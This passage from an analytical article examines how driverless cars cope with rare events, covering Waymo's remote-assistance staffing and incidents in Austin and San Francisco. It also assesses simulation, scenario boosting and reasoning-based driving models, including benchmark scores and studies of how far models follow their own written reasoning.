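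Companies describe a more modest role. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants answer specific questions from the software, which can reject their advice. They do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty at a time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Interiano (2026) describes a similar role for assistants to Aurora's driverless trucks in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*. If no assistant replies, he writes, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

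Tesla allows its assistants more control, letting them drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which compares answers from seven companies. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so outsiders can't tell what share of rare events people handle.

Waymo's staffing puts a rough limit on how often its cars can ask for help. Together, the cars drive about 24,000 miles every hour. If each request took a minute, 70 assistants could answer 4,200 an hour, or one for about every six miles driven. At 20 miles an hour and ten camera frames a second, a car records about 10,000 frames over that distance. A detector that wrongly asked for help in one frame in 10,000 would therefore take up all the assistants' time. To avoid this, engineers have to make the detector less sensitive, which makes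 it miss more of the situations in which the car needs help.

An incident in Austin in January 2026 shows how the last of Koopman's conditions can fail. A Waymo stopped for a school bus and asked an assistant a question about it. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, according to the trucking magazine Land Line. The car could have rejected the advice but didn't. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

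Neither a slow connection nor the lack of a US driving licence seems a likely cause, though Markey's office asks about both because half of Waymo's assistants work overseas. This assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's typical delay from its US centres is 0.15 seconds, which hardly matters when the bus is stationary.

### When many cars need help at once

A fleet can seem to have plenty of assistants as long as its cars get into trouble independently. Suppose the fleet averages 60 requests a minute and its assistants can answer 70. The hourly total would typically be within about 60 of 3,600, so it would almost never exceed the 4,200 requests the assistants could handle. But if a single event raised the rate to 75 a minute, 275 cars would be waiting after 55 minutes, and a new request would take about four minutes to reach a person. The stopped cars would also block others, which might then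 ask for help too.

A power cut on 20 December 2025 affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that they should proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but the requests created a backlog.

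Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to a California regulator that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

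Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. Waymos delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled, but it seems to have counted each stop as a separate car.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The distinction is useful, but the software's requests for confirmation created the demand for remote help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith raises the more basic objection that a car may not deserve to be called Level 4 if it waits for help in a live lane where a human driver would not. He also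 noticed that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so assistants might have had to free them in a particular order.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in its cars' requests about dark traffic signals. It can also now tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. These changes should help in the next power cut, but a power cut is only one reason many cars might have trouble at once. In Wuhan, China, a system malfunction stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the road, according to Engadget.

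On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks show drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's northern waterfront. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that some ran out of power and needed towing. SFist wrote that at one junction a line of Waymos waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it, and the drivers behind them were slow to realise that they had to overtake. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* cites a New York Times report that some people were stuck behind the taxis for more than three hours.

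Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement quoted in Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home*, unplanned road closures. An opinion piece, Streetsblog SF's *Lack of Good Transit Is the Real Culprit* (2026), argues that the area has no rail connections and too few buses for such a crowd. Traffic would probably have jammed badly without any driverless cars, but the cars that stopped in travel lanes made it worse. Waymo has not said whether its remote assistants were overwhelmed that night. More assistants would not have solved the whole problem, because they cannot recharge a flat battery remotely. The company also needed people and tow trucks on streets that were already full.

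San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, afterwards asked the state to make companies prove that their cars can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying them at major events. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) notes that he has little power to set such a standard because state agencies regulate the cars.

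## Do simulated rare events or reasoning models close the gap?

A car that slows down or calls for help still can't handle the situation by itself. To make such cases less common, developers have to teach cars about events that rarely appear in their recordings. Some create the missing examples in simulation or search for them in huge archives. Others start from models that have learned about the world from text and images, hoping that a car with general knowledge will need fewer examples.

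### Simulated hard cases

Xiao and colleagues also tested a remedy for the long tail, which they call RoboTron-Sim. They used the open-source driving simulator CARLA to produce 47,553 training samples and added them to the 28,130 real ones in nuScenes. The simulated samples include the team's 13 long-tail categories of dangerous event and have a much harder mix of conditions than nuScenes, with 41% at night, 52% in rain and 54% showing turns. A separate program drove the simulated car. It could read everyone's positions and intentions directly from the simulator, so it could provide good paths for the model to copy.

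Simulated data can mislead a model because the images look artificial and the cameras sit in different places from those on real cars. RoboTron-Sim, which adapts a general vision-language model to driving, uses a text prompt to identify the city and label the scene as real or simulated. It also uses a small network, called an encoder, to supply the geometry of each camera, which the model needs to convert a position in an image into a position on the road. The same pixel might correspond to a point 10 metres away for one camera and 15 metres away for another.

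The table shows the average distance between predicted and recorded paths in hard cases from nuScenes.

| Model | Trained on real data only | With simulated data added | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, an older end-to-end model | 0.88 m | 0.87 m | 1.1% |
| General vision-language model | 1.23 m | 1.14 m | 7.3% |
| RoboTron-Sim | 1.29 m | 0.67 m | 48.1% |

RoboTron-Sim's collision rate in hard cases (the share of predicted paths that would hit something) also fell by 45.8%, from 1.77% to 0.96%.

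However, "hard" here means night, rain and turns, which each make up between 11% and 20% of nuScenes. Xiao and colleagues don't give a score for any of the 13 kinds of dangerous event. They show the model's paths in a few real scenes, including one where an oncoming vehicle crosses into the car's lane, but these are too few to show how often the model succeeds. The experiment therefore suggests that simulation helps with conditions that are under-represented in the data, but doesn't show whether it helps with events that happen once in a million miles.

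The 48.1% is also large partly because RoboTron-Sim started from a weak baseline, doing worse than VAD with real data alone. Adding simulated data brought its error to 23% below VAD's. But that comparison is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives VAD an average error of 1.25 metres over the whole test set, which is impossible if its error is 0.77 metres by day and 0.94 at night. The figures probably come from different ways of averaging.

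A control experiment provides better evidence. The team also trained the model on mostly easy simulated scenes, in roughly the same proportions as nuScenes. Its error in hard cases fell only to 1.07 metres, and its collision rate hardly changed, at 1.74%. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from simulating hard scenes rather than from having more data. Simulation could also replace some real recordings. With a quarter of nuScenes and all the simulated hard cases, the model's average error over the whole test set was 0.67 metres, slightly lower than the 0.72 metres with all of nuScenes and no simulation.

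### What open-loop scores miss

All these results come from open-loop tests. After each prediction, the test moves on to the next recorded scene, so a small error never takes the car off its recorded path, and other road users never react to what it does. A good score on such a test can mean little. In Xiao and colleagues' own results, a simple network that saw no camera images had an average error of 0.35 metres, better than VAD's 0.37, when models could use data about the car's own motion. The hard-case tests withheld that data from RoboTron-Sim, so this particular shortcut is less of a concern there.

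A similar network, AD-MLP, gets a very different result when it drives. *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists a success rate of 0% for AD-MLP on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA.

Wagner and colleagues tested this more generally by comparing open-loop path errors with closed-loop driving scores on Bench2Drive scenarios. The correlation was −0.45, so path error accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in driving scores. Their own open-loop score, which accepts several reasonable manoeuvres, had a somewhat stronger correlation of 0.59.

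Xiao and colleagues also tested RoboTron-Sim on one benchmark that measures more than path error. NAVSIM scores a path out of 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, making progress and other criteria. The simulated hard cases raised RoboTron-Sim's score from 84.6 to 85.6. NAVSIM consists mainly of ordinary driving, so a small gain is unsurprising, but it is much less than a halving of path error.

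### Scenes on demand

In CARLA, somebody has to build every object and program every behaviour. The Waymo World Model, announced in February 2026, generates scenes instead (Waymo, 2026). It adapts Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned how scenes look and change by training on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar data that matches its camera images.

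Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change how the simulated car drives, for example to see what would have happened if it had gone ahead instead of yielding. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and what other road users do. They can also write a description of a change, such as adding fog or snow, or of a completely new scene. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo's sensors would record in the same place. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex and a truck with badly secured furniture on top.

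This removes one of the main limits on older simulators. But an engineer still has to think to ask for a particular event, and the generated scene may be wrong in ways that matter. Waymo can compare generated lidar data for a parked van with millions of real examples. It probably has few or no real recordings of elephants, so it is much harder to check whether the generated lidar pattern matches what an elephant's skin would really reflect.

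Waymo has published demonstrations of the model but no measurement of how much it improves driving. A fair test would be to train two versions of the software, one with generated scenes and one without, and compare them on real recordings of rare events left out of both training sets. Waymo may well have done this internally, since it says its software drives billions of miles in simulation.

One of the demonstrations shows a flooded suburban street with floating furniture. Two months after Waymo published it, the empty taxi in San Antonio detected deep water and drove in anyway. Waymo has not said whether it had trained its cars on generated floods by then, so the incident is weak evidence about the World Model. But it does show that a company can be able to simulate a hazard and still have a car that responds to it incorrectly.

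### Searching for the model's own failures

Mobileye's approach begins with scenes that a model has already got wrong. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call it scenario boosting, after boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model fails on. They point out that boosting aims to reduce the error on the single worst example, so one mislabelled image can derail it. It is also confined to the training set, which may contain too few variations of a rare scenario. Scenario boosting instead tries to minimise

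$$\max_{s}\; E_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a scenario described in words, and $G(s)$ is a source of many variations of it. For each variation, $\ell$ is the error between the model's output $f_\theta(x)$ and the right answer $y$. The formula averages the error within each scenario and picks the scenario with the highest average.

Suppose a model has an error of 3 on each of 100 images of fallen motorcyclists. On 100 images of parked cars, it has an error of 0.1 on 99 and an error of 10 on the last one, which is mislabelled. Ordinary boosting would concentrate on the mislabelled car, while scenario boosting would concentrate on the motorcyclists, because their average error is 3 and the average for parked cars is only 0.2.

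Mobileye's Meteor tool, which uses a vision-language model, carries this out in a loop:

1. A vision-language model indexes Mobileye's archive of millions of hours of driving. For each clip, it writes a description of about 120 words, scores qualities such as rarity and visibility, and records the weather and type of road.
2. Meteor proposes a cause for one of the driving model's failures, such as hidden legs, and turns it into several searches of the archive.
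3. It runs the driving model on the most informative results and accepts the proposal if the error is significantly worse than average.
4. The driving model trains on these examples. If the archive has too few, Meteor generates realistic videos of the same scenario, including versions at night or in snow.
5. The loop starts again with the retrained model.

This directly addresses the weak training signal from rare events, since the model trains on many examples of a failure instead of one among millions of uneventful clips. But averaging within a scenario can also hide a failure. If a model detects nearly everyone behind a roadside barrier but misses people in wheelchairs there, its average for "pedestrian behind a barrier" could look fine. Meteor would have to propose the narrower scenario to find the problem.

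The third step can also produce errors. If "significantly worse" means the usual 5% significance level, Meteor would accept about 50 of every 1,000 wrong proposals by chance.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have not published any results from Meteor. The most useful figures would be the model's error on new examples of a scenario before and after training, and its error on similar scenarios and in ordinary driving. The latter would show whether fixing one fault had caused another.

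### The school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests that identifying a failure may be easier than fixing it. Wired reported in March 2026 that Waymo's cars had kept passing stopped school buses even after the company collected data specifically to deal with the problem.

A stopped school bus is a familiar scenario. It has a name, a standard appearance and a clear rule, and a company can borrow a bus and film it from every angle. If targeted data worked reliably, faults in handling it should have been among the simplest to fix.

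There are several possible reasons why it wasn't. The collected examples may not have covered enough variations, such as a stop arm hidden behind another vehicle or a bus on the far side of a wide road. The software may also have recognised the bus but made a bad decision. More pictures of buses would not have prevented the Austin incident, in which a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer.

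Waymo doesn't use Meteor, so the bus incidents are evidence about targeted data collection in general. They are a reason not to assume that a fault is fixed just because the company has identified it and trained on it. To check, Waymo would have to measure how many times per thousand encounters its cars passed stopped buses before and after the update.

### General knowledge in place of examples

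Human drivers need few examples of rare events because they can draw on what they have learned outside of driving. A driver who has never seen a mattress slide off a roof rack still knows that one could fall at any moment. Driving recordings may contain no examples of this, but text and images from the internet contain a great deal about mattresses, straps and things falling off cars.

Vision-language-action models are meant to use this knowledge. Developers start with a model that has already learned from text and images and train it to produce driving paths. Many of these models first write out their reasoning, for example that the right side of the lane is closed, so the car should slow down and move left. A second part of the model then produces the path from the images and the written text.

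If this works, a model wouldn't have to learn every rare event separately, the requirement that makes learning so slow in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory. Xu and colleagues found some support for the idea. Language-based models seemed to benefit from additional driving datasets, while other kinds of model gained little. They suggest that reasoning helps a model use knowledge from recordings that look different, but they compared only a few competition entries, which differed in many other ways.

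Large models are also slow. The full version of RoboTron-Sim takes 0.61 seconds to produce a path on a powerful graphics card. In that time, a car at 30 miles an hour travels more than eight metres. A version with a much smaller language model takes 0.14 seconds and does almost as well. Waymo avoids some of this delay by splitting the work between a fast component and a slower one.

### How the Rater Feedback Score works

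Most comparisons of these models use Xu and colleagues' dataset of long-tail scenes. In such scenes, braking behind an obstacle and steering around it may both be sensible, so it would be unfair to score a model's path by its distance from a single recorded one. The team therefore created the Rater Feedback Score.

For each scene, experts choose three possible paths, at least one of which must be good. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses two for a serious fault, such as being unsafe, illegal or slow to react, and one for a minor fault, such as unnecessary braking. Raters can deduct more if several faults occur together.

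The model then proposes its own path, and the score depends on how close that path is to the rated ones after three and five seconds. At normal city speeds and above, it may be up to 1.8 metres to the side of a rated path after five seconds, or 7.2 metres ahead or behind, and still receive that path's full rating. The limits are tighter at low speeds and after three seconds. Beyond them, the score falls quickly. If $s$ is the expert rating and $k$ is the model's distance from the rated path divided by the permitted distance, the score for $k$ above 1 is

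$$s\times 0.1^{\,k-1}$$

If the best match has a rating of 9 and the model's path is 25% beyond the limit at both times, the path scores 5.1. If it is 50% beyond the limit, the formula gives 2.8, but the rules raise this to 4, the minimum for any path far from the rated ones. A path that turns right when all three experts' paths turn left also scores 4.

Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, which sets out the competition rules, averages the results over 11 types of scenario. The minimum score of 4 makes these averages look better than they would on a scale from 0 to 10. A model that scores 9 when it chooses a sensible path and 4 when it gets the scene completely wrong could average 8.1 while failing in 18% of scenes. The minimum also means that a path that harmlessly stops too early can score the same as one that hits a pedestrian.

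There is some evidence that the experts' ratings reflect good driving. In a supplement to the dataset paper, Xu and colleagues put the rated paths into a simulator in which other road users could react. The highest-rated path was also the best in simulation 82% of the time, compared with 51% for the path that scored best on a simple distance measure. However, the test used only the rated paths and didn't let any of the competing models drive.

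### A small network catches up

In 2025, the scores seemed to favour reasoning, but not consistently. The best entry with a published report, a reasoning model called Poutine, scored 7.986. Another reasoning model, AutoVLA, scored 7.556, barely above the 7.543 of Swin-Trajectory, a small network that uses three front cameras and no language model. Xu and colleagues attribute part of the difference between Poutine and AutoVLA to training. Poutine's developers used the Rater Feedback Score as a reward, whereas AutoVLA's used distance from the recorded path.

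According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal competition in 2026, but researchers can still submit models to the leaderboard. The table compares some of the main published results.

| Model | Year | Language model? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Trajectory | 2025 | No | 7.543 |
| AutoVLA | 2025 | Yes | 7.556 |
| Poutine | 2025 | Yes | 7.986 |
| RAP | 2025 | No | 8.043 |
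| DriveMA | 2026 | Yes | 8.079 |
| GGDriver | 2026 | No | 8.110 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with adjusted reasoning | 2026 | Yes | 8.135 |

*DriveMA* (2026) reports the scores for RAP and for its own model, DriveMA, which writes only a short description of its intended action before planning. The top score comes from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026), which uses Nvidia's reasoning model Alpamayo 1.5.

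*GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes very close with a small image network. Sun, Li and colleagues argue that the decisive detail in a rare scene is often tiny, such as a pedestrian 40 metres away, and that most planners lose it when they compress the camera images. Their model proposes 64 paths from a rough view of the scene, then chooses between them by examining the full-resolution image along each one. This worked better than examining the same number of randomly chosen image patches or examining every patch.

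The gap of 0.025 between first and second place is too small to show that reasoning helps. Seo and Joa's controller varied by about that much between training rounds on a separate set of scenes. GGDriver, like Poutine, learned to rank its paths using the Rater Feedback Score, so some of the progress since 2025 may reflect better training for this measure.

Still, Alpamayo's result is impressive because its developers trained it on data from a different car with different cameras. Seo and Joa converted Waymo's images to suit the model and left it unchanged, training only a small controller on 120 of Waymo's scenes. Even without that controller, it scored 8.236 on 358 other scenes. Something in its training evidently carries over to unfamiliar cars and rare events, but that could be due to the amount of driving data as much as to the reasoning.

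### Models that ignore their own reasoning

If written reasoning helps a car handle a rare event, the car should do what the reasoning recommends. Wagner and colleagues checked whether ten models do this on their KITScenes LongTail dataset. A program identified the steering and acceleration described in each model's text and compared them with the path the model planned.

Depending on the model, all four stated actions matched the planned path in only 3% to 50% of scenarios. This standard is strict, because a single mismatch counts as a failure. Taken individually, 50% to 77% of the actions matched. In one example, a model wrote that it would slow down and steer left because part of its lane was closed, but then planned to drive straight on at the same speed.

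Wagner and colleagues used a simple formula for how a car moves to convert each model's stated actions into a path, which improved the results for eight of the ten models. For those eight, the converted path scored higher than the model's original path in 60% to 86% of the cases where the scores differed. The exceptions were the best planners in the test, Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, whose original paths usually scored higher.

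The team then removed the reasoning from four driving models. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, changed by −0.06 to +0.16, and three of the four improved slightly. Even when the researchers made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the planned paths remained mostly sensible. The models seem to rely mostly on the images.

Wagner and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenarios. Alpamayo 2 averaged 5.06, compared with 3.52 for the best model without reasoning. But AutoVLA, another reasoning model, scored only 3.13, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from that of training data. Huang and colleagues list the dataset associated with Alpamayo at 1,700 hours and nuScenes, often used to train the older models, at 5.6 hours. Removing the written reasoning hardly affects the scores, so Alpamayo's lead seems more likely to come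 from differences in data and model design.

### Reasoning as a training aid

Reasoning could still help during training, even if the finished model doesn't need to write anything. Huang and colleagues tested this with their nuReasoning dataset, whose annotations describe where things are, why the car acted as it did, and how risky the alternatives would have been. A model trained on these annotations planned better than one trained without them, even when the researchers turned off its text output.

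A possible explanation is that a recorded path contains very little information about why the car took it. If a car slows down near a bus, the path alone doesn't show whether it slowed for the bus, a pedestrian behind the bus or a traffic light. The model can learn what to look for next time from an annotation that identifies the pedestrian.

Gemini wrote the explanations after seeing what the car did next, and human experts then checked them, so they are not a record of why the driver or software chose that action. Before any corrections, the experts agreed with 85% of Gemini's explanations of decisions and 76% of its assessments of alternatives. This method also needs a recording of the rare event, so it can extract more from each example but can't eliminate the need for them.

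### Letting the models drive

Seo and Joa's closed-loop tests give reasoning a bigger role than Wagner and colleagues' results do. They used Alpasim, a simulator that reconstructs real drives and redraws the scene from wherever the car goes. Alpamayo 1.5 builds its path in a series of small steps, and at each one the researchers calculated the next change to the path both with the written reasoning and without it. They then combined the two:

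$$v=v_{\text{without}}+w\,(v_{\text{with}}-v_{\text{without}})$$

Setting $w$ to 0 removes the reasoning, and setting it to 1 leaves the model unchanged. The controller chooses a new $w$ at every step, based on which values led to good paths in training. A run passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision.

| Influence of the reasoning | Runs passed, out of 300 | Collisions caused by the car |
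|---|---|---|
| Removed ($w=0$) | 243 | 21 |
| Halved ($w=0.5$) | 254 | 10 |
| Unchanged ($w=1$) | 252 | 13 |
| Adjusted at every step | 262 | 7 |

In Seo and Joa's open-loop test, removing the reasoning reduced the model's error by 3.3%, which fits Wagner and colleagues' finding that Alpamayo plans slightly better without it. But when the model drove, removing the reasoning led to eight more collisions, so open-loop tests may underestimate how much the reasoning helps. The team ran each scene only once per setting, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

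The best version still failed 38 times in 50 minutes of driving, split into runs of about ten seconds each, or roughly once every 80 seconds. Some failures may come from flaws in the reconstructed scenes, and this research model planned a new path only every 2.5 seconds, which is a disadvantage in traffic. The researchers don't say that they chose the scenes for being rare. A model that fails this often in general driving needs to improve a great deal before one-in-a-million events become the main concern.
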